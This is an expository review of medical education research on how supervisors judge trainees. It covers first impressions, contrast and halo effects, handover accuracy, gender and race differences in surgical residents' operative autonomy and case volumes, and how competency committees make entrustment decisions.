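If a trainee performs equally well throughout, the final mark can't show whether the examiner relied on a first impression, so Wood's group made videos in which the performance changed partway through. In *Implicit versus explicit first impressions in performance-based assessment* (2023), 45 physicians rated workplace videos, and 23 of them also gave an early rating. Among those 23, the average rating of trainees who started well fell from 5.94 to 3.02, while the average for those who started badly rose from 2.44 to 3.96. The other 22 rated only at the end and gave similar final marks, so stating an early opinion doesn't seem to have changed the result. Trainees who started well received lower final ratings than those who started badly, which is the opposite of what would happen if first impressions determined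 the final mark.

Steinmann, Otto and colleagues (2025), in *Adjustment of Assessors' First Impressions Differs by Student Ethnicity*, found much the same with 81 Dutch physicians, who rated students played by actresses on a ten-point scale after one minute and again after five. Ratings fell by 3.1 to 3.4 points when a good start turned bad and rose by 2.1 to 2.5 points when a bad start turned good. Both changes were larger for actresses of Turkish or Moroccan origin than for those of Dutch origin, although first impressions of the two groups did not differ significantly. Steinmann and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have watched the minority students more closely.

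These experiments show that physicians can revise a first impression, but the conditions made it easy. The physicians only had to watch, and the evidence against their first opinion appeared on the screen a few minutes later. In practice, an attending who likes a resident's first presentation may decide not to watch him examine the next patient, and then she won't see anything that could change her mind.

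First impressions may also contain some real information. In *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a study of admissions interviews, raters recorded an impression as soon as each applicant entered the room. Both this impression and the score for the five-minute interview task that followed weakly predicted the applicant's marks in communication exams 18 months later, and neither improved on the other's prediction. This gives some support to quick impressions of how someone talks to people, but it is not evidence that such impressions can predict procedural skills, such as placing a central line safely.

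### The trainee seen just before

The marks physicians give a trainee can also depend on whom they have just seen. In a 2012 experiment by Peter Yeates, Kevin Eva and two others, 20 attendings in England and Wales watched three good performances by first-year doctors, while 21 watched three poor ones. Everyone then rated the same three borderline performances on a six-point scale. Attendings who had seen good performances gave an average score of 2.7, and those who had seen poor ones gave 3.4. The first group gave a passing score in 5 of 60 ratings and the second in 25 of 63. Eva concluded, in UBC News' *Examiners tend to grade relative to work already seen* (2012), that judgments of performance are probably relative, in figure skating as well as clinical skill.

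This is called a contrast effect because the rating moves away from the standard of the earlier performances. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022) reports that the effect accounted for 24 percent of the variation in scores in such experiments, and examiners' general strictness or generosity for 18 percent.

Seeing one earlier performance can bias how a clinician rates the next. In *Relatively speaking* (2015), 61 clinicians watched good, borderline and poor performances in different orders. A good performance averaged 5.01 after a poor one, compared with 4.36 when nothing had biased the rater, a difference of 1.3 standard deviations. A borderline performance averaged 2.96 after a good one and 3.55 otherwise, a difference of 0.7 standard deviations. The clinicians' written comments shifted in the same direction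 as their scores, so the bias didn't come merely from trouble turning an opinion into a number.

The contrast effect seems weaker outside the laboratory. In *Are Examiners' Judgments in OSCE-Style Assessments Influenced by Contrast Effects?*, Yeates, Moreau and Eva looked for it in the records of a British clinical exam and a Canadian set of admissions interviews. They found patterns consistent with contrast, but these explained only 5 to 11 percent of the variation. The 2022 study found no contrast effect in a medical school exam where examiners scored videos in between live students. The videos averaged 19.5 out of 27 points after stronger students and 18.9 after weaker ones. Contrast would produce the opposite pattern, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The live students may have been too similar to produce the effect. The examiners also knew the correct diagnosis and had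 detailed scoring criteria, which attendings on a ward usually lack.

By analogy, an attending who has just spent two weeks with an outstanding resident may underrate an ordinary one. She probably wouldn't mention this contrast effect in an interview. The review *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* reports that examiners have little insight into their own susceptibility to it.

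### Halo effects and self-fulfilling judgments

The halo effects that ten Cate's group warned about can also make a supervisor's impression of one quality affect their judgment of another. For example, a resident who presents a case fluently may get credit for a careful examination that the attending never saw. A resident's reputation can have the same effect before the attending has met them.

Experiments on reputation have produced mixed results, according to *Does learner handover bias ratings, entrustment decisions, and feedback across repeated encounters* (Humphrey-Murto, D'Aoust and colleagues, 2025). In one, supervisors rated the same performances lower after reading that the resident was weak than after reading that he was very strong. In another, hearing only that a resident was "above-average" or "below-average" shifted the ratings. A third found no bias when the advance information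 described minor weaknesses.

Humphrey-Murto and colleagues' own experiment is unusual because it included ratings of entrustment. They gave 57 physicians a good report on a resident, a bad report or none, then showed them five videos of him. The physicians chose an entrustment level from 1 ("I would need to do") to 5 ("I would not need to be there"). The averages were 3.42 after a good report, 3.62 after a bad one and 3.26 with no report, and the differences were not significant. This is only weak evidence that reputation doesn't matter. The researchers calculated that they would have needed nearly 200 physicians in each group to detect differences so small, and about a third of the physicians who read a report doubted it or weren't sure whether to believe it.

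A reputation can do more harm if it changes what the resident gets to do, because it can then become self-fulfilling. In an earlier study that Humphrey-Murto and colleagues describe, faculty said they had entrusted a resident with less after hearing something negative, although they had never worked with the resident. Suppose an attending hears that a resident is weak and gives him only patients with simple problems. He gets no practice with sicker patients, and after two weeks she can truthfully tell the next attending that he has never shown he can manage them.

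Video experiments can't show whether a physician's first impression changes how a trainee performs, because a recorded trainee performs the same way whatever the physician thinks of him. The closest evidence that Humphrey-Murto and colleagues cite comes from job interviews. When interviewers had a favorable first impression, both they and the applicants behaved in ways that tended to confirm it.

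### Whether a convincing handover is a correct one

The field observers in Canada saw supervisors judge trainees by how they talked about patients, but didn't test whether what the trainees said was accurate. Moore, Bain-Donohue and colleagues (2021) tested this in *It sounds like a good handover but can I trust it*. They studied medical students at the end of long placements in rural Australia, who assessed patients and then handed them over to a supervisor with a spoken report. The supervisor rated how confident they were that the report gave an accurate picture, then saw the patient and rated how closely the patient's condition matched it.

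The results for 114 handovers, given by 25 students and rated by 42 supervisors, were as follows.

| Supervisor's confidence in the handover | Fully accurate | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 63 | 4 |
| Less than full | 27 | 20 |

Handovers were fully accurate 94 percent of the time when supervisors were fully confident in them and 57 percent of the time when supervisors had doubts. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.585. Moore and colleagues concluded that clinicians can usually trust their gut feeling about a handover.

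The supervisors' doubts identified less accurate handovers fairly well. Supervisors doubted 20 of the 24 less accurate handovers, but they also doubted 27 that were fully accurate, more than half of all the handovers they doubted. These false alarms are acceptable if the supervisor only takes a second look at the patient, but they are more of a problem if she also thinks less of the student.

The handover study probably overstates how good supervisors' judgment is, because the same person rated both the handover and its accuracy, and someone who has believed a story may then see the patient in light of it. *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* gives some reason for this concern. In that experiment, residents tended to accept suggested diagnoses, including wrong ones, and the accuracy of earlier suggestions made no difference. A stricter version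 of the handover study would have a second doctor examine the patient without hearing the student's report.

Most of the supervisors already knew the students, so their confidence may have come partly from months of working together rather than from how the handover sounded. A checklist of what the handover contained, which leaves less room for such knowledge, had a weaker correlation with accuracy (0.419). The study also wasn't designed to catch deliberate invention. A student who made up a normal lung examination for a patient with normal lungs would have received full marks for accuracy.

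### Confidence

Trainees who sound sure of themselves may seem more competent than they are. Moore and colleagues point out that a confident, well-organized salesperson can sell a product that doesn't work. They also suggest that supervisors may have doubted some accurate handovers because the student lacked confidence or was poorly organized, but they did not measure students' confidence. None of the experiments described here varied a trainee's confidence while keeping the facts the same, so they can't show how often confidence misleads supervisors. Researchers could test this by having an actor give one correct and one incorrect handover, each in a confident voice and again in a hesitant one.

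More is known about the confidence of the person judging. Wood's review reports that raters' confidence is only weakly related to their accuracy. In the 2017 experiment, examiners who felt sure of their rating after a minute were no less likely to change it later than those who felt unsure. The Dutch physicians were also fairly confident after a minute, averaging between 5.1 and 5.4 on a seven-point scale, just before every performance changed for better or worse. Their judgments of the first minute may have been right, but their confidence did not indicate how the performance would go over the next four minutes.

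This does not necessarily conflict with the handover study, where supervisors' confidence was a useful guide. Those supervisors were judging whether particular facts a student gave about a patient were right. They usually knew the student and could ask questions first, whereas the examiners were judging the general ability of a stranger on a screen.

### The first night on call as a test

Some of the Chicago attendings interviewed by Choo and colleagues used the first night on call to test a resident. This is reasonable when an attending has seen very little of the resident and a mistake could kill someone. One relevant observation is better than none when the attending has to choose how closely to supervise the second night.

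How much a supervisor learns from a resident's first night depends on whether a patient requires a call. Suppose one new resident in ten is unsafe and calls in only 30 percent of the cases where he should, while the others call in 95 percent. If a resident fails to make a needed call on the first night, the chance that he is unsafe rises from 10 to 61 percent. That is ample reason to supervise him closely the next night, but not to dismiss him as unsafe, since 39 percent of residents who failed this test would be safe ones who had made a single mistake.

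If the trainee then calls appropriately about the next two patients who need it, the attending's estimate falls from 61 percent to 33 percent and then to 13 percent. But if she reacts to the first night by staying beside him, he has no occasion to call and her estimate stays at 61 percent. The first result then biases her judgment, even though she interpreted it correctly. She could avoid this by letting him manage some patients alone while she checks them herself, so that he still has to decide when to call.

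An attending's first impression of a resident may also depend on how difficult the first case is. Humphrey-Murto and colleagues tried to script five average performances by one resident, but his mean entrustment rating was 3.91 with a woman who had heart failure and 2.84 with a man who had a serious urinary infection. The first rating is close to the level at which a supervisor would stay nearby just in case, and the second is close to the level at which a supervisor would expect to prompt him from time to time.

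### Marks, permission and simulated patients

The experiments on contrast and changing performances measured marks, and a biased mark doesn't necessarily lead to a biased decision about supervision. In Humphrey-Murto and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between physicians' performance scores and entrustment ratings ranged from 0.49 to 0.72 across the videos, so scores accounted for about a quarter to a half of the variation in entrustment. Even the entrustment ratings were hypothetical, because no physician had to leave a patient with the resident.

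Supervisors' entrustment decisions seem to depend partly on whether a real patient is involved. Jeyalingam, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in the *2021 Simulation Summit Webinar Series*, studied how seven gastroenterology supervisors in Toronto judged trainees performing a polypectomy, the removal of a small growth from the bowel through a flexible tube with a camera. The supervisors assessed trainees with real patients and then, about three weeks later, on a simulator, and gave an interview after each assessment. They felt freer to make entrustment decisions in simulation because no real patient was involved. They also differed in what they meant by entrustment, and a single supervisor's meaning could change. Jeyalingam and colleagues concluded that training programs can't treat the two kinds of assessment as equivalent. Because the real procedure always came first, the supervisors' memory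 of it may have influenced how they judged the simulated one.

In *The influence of students' prior clinical skills and context characteristics*, students' scores on a standardized exam hardly predicted how trainers later rated them on clinical placements. The trainer's position, the size of the clinic and the complexity of the task influenced the ratings more. Trainers gave nearly everyone high ratings, which left little variation for the exam to predict, so the weak link doesn't show that the exam was a bad test of skill.

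Some of the Toronto supervisors wanted to see how a trainee responded to a complication before they felt comfortable entrusting the procedure to that trainee. One advantage of simulation is that an instructor can stage a complication. A supervisor working with real patients may wait months for one, and will then have to decide within seconds whether to take over.

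## Operating-room records on gender and race

During an operation, surgeons watch the resident work and repeatedly decide whether to take over. Afterwards they can rate how well the resident operated and how much they helped. Researchers can use these two ratings to test whether residents who perform equally well get equal freedom. Most of these studies have compared women with men, and very few have compared racial or ethnic groups.

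### The Zwisch scale and the SIMPL app

The Zwisch scale measures operative autonomy, or how much of an operation a resident does without the attending's guidance. In a gallbladder removal, for example, the lowest level is "show and tell," where the attending does the important steps and explains them. With "active help," the resident operates but the attending leads, perhaps by exposing each structure and naming the next move. With "passive help," the resident leads and the attending assists. At the top level, "supervision only," the attending watches and steps in only for safety. The attending is present even at this level, so the scale doesn't show whether she would let the resident operate alone.

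Many American programs record these ratings in SIMPL, a smartphone app from the Society for Improving Medical Professional Learning. The attending and the resident each choose the level that applied to most of the critical part of the operation, and neither sees the other's answer until both have submitted. They also rate whether the case was in the easiest, middle or hardest third of its kind. The attending can dictate feedback and also rates the resident's performance on a five-point scale from "critical deficiency" to "exceptional." The app asks for this rating only if the resident got more than show and tell, according to *Autonomy in the Operating Room* (2021), a study of 71 training programs.

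### Equal autonomy, unequal performance ratings

Filiberto, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Resident Operative Autonomy and Attending Verbal Feedback Differ*, used SIMPL records of 2,683 operations at 54 American general surgery programs. Attendings reported almost the same autonomy for women and men but more often rated the men as inexperienced with the procedure.

| Attending's rating | Operations by women | Operations by men |
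|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: active help | 54.9% | 55.0% |
| Autonomy: passive help | 32.6% | 33.4% |
| Autonomy: supervision only | 12.5% | 11.5% |
| Performance: critical deficiency | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Performance: inexperienced | 12.1% | 17.5% |
| Performance: intermediate | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| Performance: practice-ready | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Performance: exceptional | 3.3% | 3.0% |

Filiberto and colleagues concluded that men had more autonomy relative to their performance. To compare the two, they scored performance from 1 to 5 and autonomy from 2 (show and tell) to 5 (supervision only), then subtracted performance from autonomy. The published counts give these averages:

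Women: 3.576 − 3.253 = 0.323

Men: 3.565 − 3.168 = 0.397

The men's lead of about 0.07 comes entirely from their lower performance ratings, since women had marginally more autonomy.

Subtracting the performance score from the autonomy score assumes that each step up in performance should earn one step more autonomy, which neither scale supports. It also favors whichever group has more weak performers. No operation in the sample was rated below active help, which scores 3, so a resident rated inexperienced (2) can't score below +1, while one rated exceptional (5) can't score above 0. If attendings ignored gender and gave active help to every resident rated intermediate or below, passive help to the practice-ready and supervision only to the exceptional, men would still score about 0.05 higher, which is most of the gap that Filiberto and colleagues found. When they compared women and men with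 the same performance rating, they found no significant difference at any level, although each comparison included fewer operations.

The sample is also a small and unusual part of the SIMPL records. Filiberto and colleagues wanted to analyze dictated feedback as well, and only 2.7 percent of the 98,784 evaluations submitted by attendings ended up in the study. Attendings who take the time to dictate may supervise differently from the rest. Operations at the show-and-tell level are missing, presumably because they had no performance rating, so the study can't show whether attendings were more likely to take over almost completely when the trainee was a woman.

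The statistical tests treated each operation as independent, even though the same residents and attendings could appear many times, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The tests also didn't adjust for the residency program. *SIMPL data, complex procedures*, an analysis of senior residents' stomach and weight-loss surgery, attributed about a third of the variation in performance ratings to the program. If programs with more men also rated more harshly, men would seem to perform worse even if every attending treated women and men the same.

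### The same attending and the same operation

*Autonomy in the Operating Room* avoids several of these problems. It covers 39,621 evaluations by attendings, and its main analysis compares women and men at the same stage of training who did the same procedure with the same attending. Attendings rated women's autonomy 0.02 of a level lower on the four-level Zwisch scale, equivalent to rating one in 50 of the women's operations a full level lower. In the hardest third of cases, the gap was 0.05. Autonomy rose by about 0.13 of a level with each year of training, so the overall gap equals roughly eight weeks of progress.

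There was no gap at the start of training, but one emerged as residents advanced. Attendings' performance ratings did not differ significantly between women and men. These results are nearly the reverse of Filiberto and colleagues' findings, although both studies used SIMPL records from overlapping years. The larger study deserves more weight because its comparisons are closer and it did not depend on dictated feedback.

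Both male and female attendings contributed to the gap. In the hardest cases, female attendings gave women 0.14 of a level less autonomy than men, while the difference under male attendings was small and not statistically significant. In easier cases, male attendings, not female ones, gave women slightly less.

The researchers didn't adjust autonomy for performance ratings because an attending's bias could affect both. If an attending underrates women's skill and therefore gives them less autonomy, adjusting for the ratings would hide that bias.

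Three smaller studies also found less autonomy for women. *Gender Differences in Operative Autonomy Using the Surgical Autonomy Program* (2024) covered 11,894 cases at eight neurosurgery departments, where attendings rated autonomy separately for the opening, exposure, critical part and closure. The odds of a higher autonomy level were 19 percent lower for women than for men, and 23 percent lower in a hard case than in an average one. But only 32 of the 128 residents were women, and the app did not record a separate rating of skill.

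In a still smaller study of thoracic surgery, *The Effect of Gender on Resident Autonomy in the Operating room* (2017), Meyerson, Sternbach and colleagues collected ratings at seven academic centers for 33 residents, only about six of them women. Attendings reported giving only passive help or supervision in 30.3 percent of evaluations of women and 36.7 percent of evaluations of men. The published *p*-value is 0.02, but a simple comparison of the two percentages gives about 0.16, so the published figure may come from a comparison of all four rating levels. Residents' own ratings showed a wider gap, 19.3 percent for women and 33.3 percent for men.

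*Resident autonomy in the operating room* (Hoops, Heston and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to comparing equally skilled residents. It covers laparoscopic operations (done through small cuts with a camera) by 106 residents at one institution, and uses both attendings' ratings and residents' results on standard tasks in a skills laboratory. Women got more guidance during operations than men, even though their technical performance was similar. However, the feedback form recorded the guidance a resident *needed*, and an attending who helps too soon may believe the resident needed it.

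### Studies that found no gap or the opposite

Other researchers put trained observers in the operating room instead of relying on the attending's account. Baker, Evans and colleagues (2025) did this for 337 operations at four university programs in *Multi-institutional study examining intraoperative entrustment and resident sex*. They found no overall association between a resident's sex and entrustment, although at one program men scored higher both on how much the surgeon entrusted to them and on how ready for it they seemed. Using observers has an advantage because attendings differ greatly as raters, while an observer applies the same standard to every surgeon. But surgeons may treat residents more equally when they know they are being observed, as Filiberto and colleagues point out about earlier studies of this kind.

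*Meaningful autonomy in general surgery training* (2020) found no effect of gender on Zwisch ratings in a general surgery residency. *Closing the Gap* also found none in 516 evaluations from urologists and residents in Michigan. Studies of this size can't rule out a gap like the one in the larger SIMPL study. If ratings vary as much as they did in Filiberto and colleagues' sample, researchers would need about 3,100 operations by each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 0.05, and about 19,000 by each to detect 0.02. With 516 evaluations, they would probably miss any gap much smaller than 0.17.

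*Comparison of Performance Score for Female and Male Residents in General Surgery* (Skjold-Ødegaard, Ersdal and colleagues, 2021) found that women scored higher than men at one hospital in Norway. Supervisors rated 19 junior residents during 165 laparoscopic appendix removals. The score ran from 1, when the supervisor had to do the step, to 6, for a performance that "could not be better," so it measured help as well as skill. Women scored higher with both male and female supervisors, and men supervised by men scored lowest.

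Skjold-Ødegaard and colleagues suggest that Norway's relative gender equality may be part of the reason. With only 19 residents, though, a few talented women could produce the same result. The operation was also basic, and four in five supervisors were senior residents. In the larger American study, the gap was absent at the start of training and clearest in the hardest cases, so a study of junior residents removing appendixes would probably have missed it even in the United States.

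Jones, Prusmetikul and Whitehorn (2024) found the same disagreement in their review of 53 papers, *Differential attainment in assessment of postgraduate surgical trainees*. Two research groups had found no gender difference in the autonomy attendings granted. Others had found that attendings granted women less autonomy, and only one of those groups also found lower performance scores for women.

### Counting operations

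Small differences in autonomy might add up over several years of training, so some researchers count how many operations residents have done by graduation. *Gender Differences in Case Volume Among Ophthalmology Resident Graduates, 2014-2023* (Culican, Syed and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the logs of all 4,811 residents who graduated from accredited American eye-surgery programs in those years. Women reported an average of 562 procedures and men 605, a gap of 7.4 percent. For cataract surgery, the averages were 184 and 193. Both groups averaged far more than the required 86 cataract operations, so the gap doesn't mean that women graduated unqualified.

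An earlier study of 24 eye-surgery programs suggests that parental leave doesn't explain the gender gap in operations. Rei, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Differences in Surgical Case Volume Among Neurosurgery Residents*, report that women in that study who took leave did only two fewer cataract operations than women who didn't, while men who took leave did 27.5 more than other men. Rei and colleagues found no gender gap in their own logs from two neurosurgery programs, but the logs included only nine women.

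Residents' career plans may explain part of the gap. The gap was largest in laser and other surgery to correct eyesight, where women did 25 percent fewer procedures. Women make up 14 percent of specialists in that field. There was no gap in operations for misaligned eyes, which are common in pediatric ophthalmology, where 55 percent of specialists are women. Residents have a reason to seek out extra cases in the field they plan to enter. But they may also choose the fields in which attendings gave them the most to do.

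### Race and ethnicity

There is little evidence on race. Sixteen of the papers that Jones and colleagues reviewed considered ethnicity or country of graduation, but none of those they describe in that part of the review measured trainees' autonomy in the operating room. SIMPL records, as Filiberto and colleagues describe them, include the resident's gender and year of training but not race.

Case logs provide the best numbers. Of the eye-surgery graduates, 343 belonged to groups underrepresented in medicine, defined here as Black, Hispanic, American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander residents. They reported an average of 558 procedures, compared with 590 for other graduates. The gap is about 5 percent, but could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 percent. There was no clear difference in cataract surgery, and these residents did more retinal operations. More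 than half of them were women, compared with about 41 percent of the other graduates. Because women reported fewer procedures than men, this alone would account for about 6 procedures of the 32-procedure gap.

In general surgery, *Defining the disparity* used logs from 1,343 graduates of 20 programs to compare the quarter with the fewest operations with the rest. Residents from underrepresented groups made up 22 percent of the low-volume quarter and 14 percent of the rest, while women made up 41 and 34 percent. Culican and colleagues also cite a multi-institution study in which Black residents graduated with fewer operations than nonminority residents. *Investigating racial/ethnic differences in procedure experience in obstetrics & gynecology trainees* (GiglioAyers, Foley and colleagues, 2024) examined logs at a single institution. According to Culican and colleagues, underrepresented residents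 there had done fewer procedures in total.

A log records that a resident took part in an operation, but not how much of it the attending let the resident do. A shortage of cases could also have causes outside the operating room. A national survey reported in HealthDay's *About One-Third of Surgical Residents Lack Meaningful Mentorship* (2024) found that non-White or Hispanic residents were less likely than non-Hispanic White residents to have a meaningful mentor. Surgeons seem to give more freedom to residents they know well, so residents with fewer of these relationships could get less autonomy even if every surgeon treated the residents they knew well equally.

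The largest set of records covers the race and sex of patients, not residents. According to *Why Not This Case*, the operating-room nurse at Veterans Affairs hospitals notes who operates and how closely the attending is involved, so the record doesn't depend on the surgeon's opinion. *Patient inequities in affording surgical resident operative autonomy* (2023) analyzed records of 618,578 of these operations. Residents operated without the attending scrubbed in (dressed and ready to operate) on 6.3 percent of male patients and 5.3 percent of female patients. The same researchers had earlier found that residents got this autonomy more often on Black patients. That finding raises a question about which patients bear the risks of training, but it doesn't show whether Black residents get less autonomy than White ones.

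Researchers have also looked for bias in written feedback. In *Assessing supervisor versus trainee viewpoints of entrustment*, Gin, ten Cate and colleagues (2024) used language models to analyze about 24,000 records of feedback conversations between medical students and supervisors. Each record included an entrustment rating. Students' own accounts were slightly more positive in tone when the student was male or from an underrepresented group, but the entrustment ratings did not differ in these ways, whether students or supervisors had recorded them. This is some evidence against a large demographic bias in entrustment, but it may not apply to surgical residents, who get much more independence than medical students.

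In Filiberto and colleagues' sample, a language model classed 62 percent of attendings' comments about women as positive, compared with 57 percent of those about men. Its developers had trained it on movie reviews, so it may misclassify surgical feedback. If its classifications are accurate, more positive feedback doesn't necessarily come with more autonomy.

### What could cause the gap

The simplest explanation is that attendings are biased in granting autonomy and take over sooner from a woman than from an equally skilled man. The larger SIMPL study and the laparoscopy study both fit this explanation. But attendings' ratings might also be biased, and the two kinds of bias are hard to separate because the amount of help a resident gets affects how good the resident looks.

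The men in Filiberto and colleagues' sample received lower performance ratings than the women, which may have happened because attendings let the men attempt harder steps. Suppose two equally skilled residents each remove a gallbladder and slow down at the duct they must cut. The attending takes over that step from the woman but lets the man struggle through it. The man's operation looks clumsier, so the attending rates him as inexperienced, while the woman looks competent because she did only the easier steps. Men would also receive lower ratings if attendings were reluctant to criticize women, or if the men in the sample were in fact less skilled.

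Evidence that raters judge women differently is mixed. Jones and colleagues describe a study of laparoscopic skill in which scores from anonymous videos did not differ between women and men, but anonymous and non-anonymous scores agreed less well for women. According to the same review, *An Analysis of Gender Bias in Plastic Surgery Resident Assessment*, by Cooney, Aravind and colleagues, found that male attendings rated female residents lower than male residents, while female attendings rated both alike. Bias in one rating could also affect the other through a halo effect, since the attending usually gives both within a minute or two.

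Case mix probably explains only a small part of the autonomy gap. In the larger SIMPL study, 22 percent of women's logged cases and 24 percent of men's were in the hardest third. Attendings tend to give less autonomy in hard cases, so this difference should have given women slightly more autonomy. The gap also remained when the researchers compared women and men on the same procedures. However, if attendings or schedulers steer difficult operations toward men, the difference in cases is itself unequal treatment, and adjusting for difficulty hides it.

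Residents may also differ in how much they ask to do. Women in the larger SIMPL study rated their own autonomy and performance about 0.07 lower than men did, even when attendings had rated them the same. A resident who doubts herself may hand over the instruments sooner or not ask for the next step. But having less autonomy can also lower a resident's confidence, and the ratings don't show which came first.

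The neurosurgery study provides some evidence against the idea that women get less autonomy because they aim lower. Before each operation, the resident and attending agreed on which part the resident would focus on. Women were about as likely as men to focus on an advanced part, yet they got less autonomy. The attending helped choose the part, though, so the choice doesn't reflect only what the resident wanted. Women also reported useful feedback on the form after 74 percent of their cases, compared with 81 percent for men, which would make it harder for them to judge what they were ready to try.

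Awareness of a stereotype might also make women perform worse. Myers, Dasari and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial with surgical residents, described in *Effects of Gender Bias and Stereotypes in Surgical Training*. Jones and colleagues report that the trial found no such effect on women's skill.

### Separating the explanations

Bias in rating is the easiest to test. A laparoscopic camera shows the instruments but not the surgeon, so researchers could show the same recording to many attendings and tell half that the resident is a woman and half that the resident is a man. Any difference in the average ratings would come from what the attendings believed about the resident. Researchers could test for racial bias in a similar way by giving the resident names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds.

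Testing for bias in granting autonomy requires real operations. Researchers would first measure each resident's skill in a laboratory, with raters who don't know who is operating, and then randomly assign residents to suitable cases and attendings. During the operation, they would record who does each step and when the attending takes over, instead of asking the attending afterwards. If attendings took over sooner from women than from men with the same laboratory scores, differences in case mix or rating habits could not explain the gap.

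A study could test how much the gap depends on what residents ask for by having each resident list the steps they want to do before an operation begins. In a random half of the operations, the attending would see the list and have to let the resident start each step on it, or write down a reason for not doing so. If the gap comes mainly from women not speaking up, it should shrink in those operations. If women and men ask for the same steps but attendings still take over sooner from women, the attendings are more likely to be the cause.

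A study of race would also need many more residents from underrepresented groups than any one program has. If these residents did 7 percent of the operations, roughly their share of the eye-surgery graduates, researchers would need about 24,000 operations to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 0.05 on the Zwisch scale, and more to account for repeated operations by the same residents. SIMPL had already collected four times as many attending evaluations by 2021, so researchers mainly lack a link between those evaluations and residents' self-reported race.

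## Committee decisions compared with bedside decisions

Attendings rate residents on single operations, shifts and rotations, and these ratings go into each resident's file. A group of faculty called a clinical competency committee later reviews the file to decide how the resident is progressing. *We need to talk* (Hemmer and Kelly, 2017) notes that ACGME requires every residency program it accredits to have such a committee. Members often judge residents they have never watched with a patient, so they depend on what bedside supervisors wrote down or are willing to say.

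### What a committee sees and what it can permit

Daniel Schumacher, a pediatrician in Cincinnati, has led much of the research on these committees. His group's *Influence of Clinical Competency Committee Review Process on Summative Resident Assessment Decisions* (2018) surveyed 155 committee members at 14 American pediatric programs. At eight programs, one member normally read a resident's file before the full meeting, and at the other six at least two did. The main reader typically spent an hour on it. Nearly all members read the written comments on end-of-rotation forms. In *An Analysis of Written and Numeric Scores in End-of-Rotation Forms* (2023), Anderson, Rowland and colleagues cite earlier studies in which both the grades and the comments on these forms skewed positive.

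Committee meetings can be quick. In *The role of previously undocumented data in the assessment of medical trainees*, Tam, Wadhwa and colleagues (2020) observed a committee in a small Canadian subspecialty program discuss six trainees in 90 minutes. For each trainee, a mentor spoke for two to four minutes and the chair read out rotation evaluations, exam scores and research progress. The members then talked for about ten minutes.

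The decisions a committee can make differ by country. Van Enk and ten Cate (2020), in *"Languaging" tacit judgment in formal postgraduate assessment*, explain that North American programs formally record only ad hoc entrustment, and their committees use those records to decide whether a resident should advance. A Dutch committee can also make a summative decision, which grants lasting permission for a particular activity. In one Dutch pediatrics program, every supervisor fills in an electronic form before the committee meets. The committee then discusses where the forms differ, without the resident present, and must reach consensus.

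*Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace* compares a committee's permission to work unsupervised to a license to practice a single activity. But other departments and hospitals in the Netherlands don't always accept that permission, according to van Enk and ten Cate. The law can also limit what a committee may permit. Attending anesthesiologists in the United States and Canada have to be present during a case, whatever a committee thinks of the resident.

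### After ten years of formal grants

Dutch obstetrics and gynecology is a good place to see whether formally authorizing residents to work unsupervised changes what supervisors let them do on a given day. Since 2005, its programs have formally entrusted residents with 74 activities, from performing a caesarean section to breaking bad news. For *Formal Versus Informal Judgments* (2018), researchers surveyed the country's program directors, 54 of whom replied, and interviewed 12 faculty members.

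All but one of the directors liked working with progressive entrustment, but only 22 of the 54 agreed that a resident entrusted with every activity in the curriculum was a competent gynecologist. Those who disagreed said, among other things, that the decisions neglected communication and collaboration.

In the interviews, faculty said formal grants gave them a shared vocabulary and helped them give feedback. When deciding whether a resident could work alone that day, they relied more on informal judgment because they could reverse it. One said that supervisors often let residents work independently without looking at the records. Another described residents who were formally entrusted while everyone still thought, "I do not trust this resident to be completely responsible for my patient." A resident may also already work alone without the formal grant. One interviewee, however, treated the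 grant as settled once all the faculty had agreed: "We do not reconsider that decision in every night shift."

The grant therefore seems to change daily supervision less than its wording implies. How much less is unknown, because the researchers did not observe any shifts or compare supervision before and after a grant.

The directors also chose the three most important of seven factors in letting a resident do something independently. Colleagues' experience with the resident was chosen by 81 percent, the number of workplace assessments by 59 percent, and the director's own experience by 56 percent. Only 19 percent chose performance on nontechnical competencies, but directors may still have considered character through their colleagues' opinions, since a colleague who says "I'd leave her alone with my patients" may be talking about honesty as much as skill.

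### Whether committees ratify expected progress

For *Making prospective entrustment decisions* (2022), Schumacher's group interviewed 23 faculty members who sat on American residency and medical school committees. The faculty members described a trainee's ability to know their limits and seek help as the foundation of their decisions. But most presumed that trainees were ready to progress, and commonly let them do so unless there were "red flags." The committees often lacked enough trustworthy data to do otherwise.

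These two findings are in tension because a committee that looks for red flags will pass a resident with poor discernment if nobody noticed the problem, or if somebody noticed but didn't write it down.

The group found the same default in *A realist synthesis of prospective entrustment decision making*, which reviewed 52 papers to work out how and why committees reach their decisions. The group then tested the resulting theory against four committee meetings and 18 interviews at eight sites in *A realist evaluation of prospective entrustment decisions* (2024). The findings supported the theory. Committees did work hard on some residents, but more to help them develop than to decide whether to entrust them. An independent test would still be useful, since the same researchers built and tested the theory and observed only four meetings.

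The levels that committees assign look much less like automatic approval than bedside decisions do. *Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities* (Schumacher, West and colleagues, 2020) examined 25,503 supervision levels that committees at 23 programs assigned to 1,987 pediatric residents. By the end of training, at least 90 percent of residents had reached the level for unsupervised practice on only 8 of 17 activities. For common behavioral and mental health problems, 58 percent of residents had reached it.

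Committees in Taiwan were also willing to mark residents below the expected level. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Analytics of a National Entrustable Professional Activities Platform*, analyzed 3,504 summative decisions about 292 ear, nose and throat residents. Residents met the national target for their year in 73 percent of the decisions, but final-year residents fell short in 399 of 600. The final-year target was demanding, since it required residents to be ready to supervise others in 11 of the 12 activities. Still, in at least a quarter of the final-year decisions, the committee thought the resident needed indirect or closer supervision.

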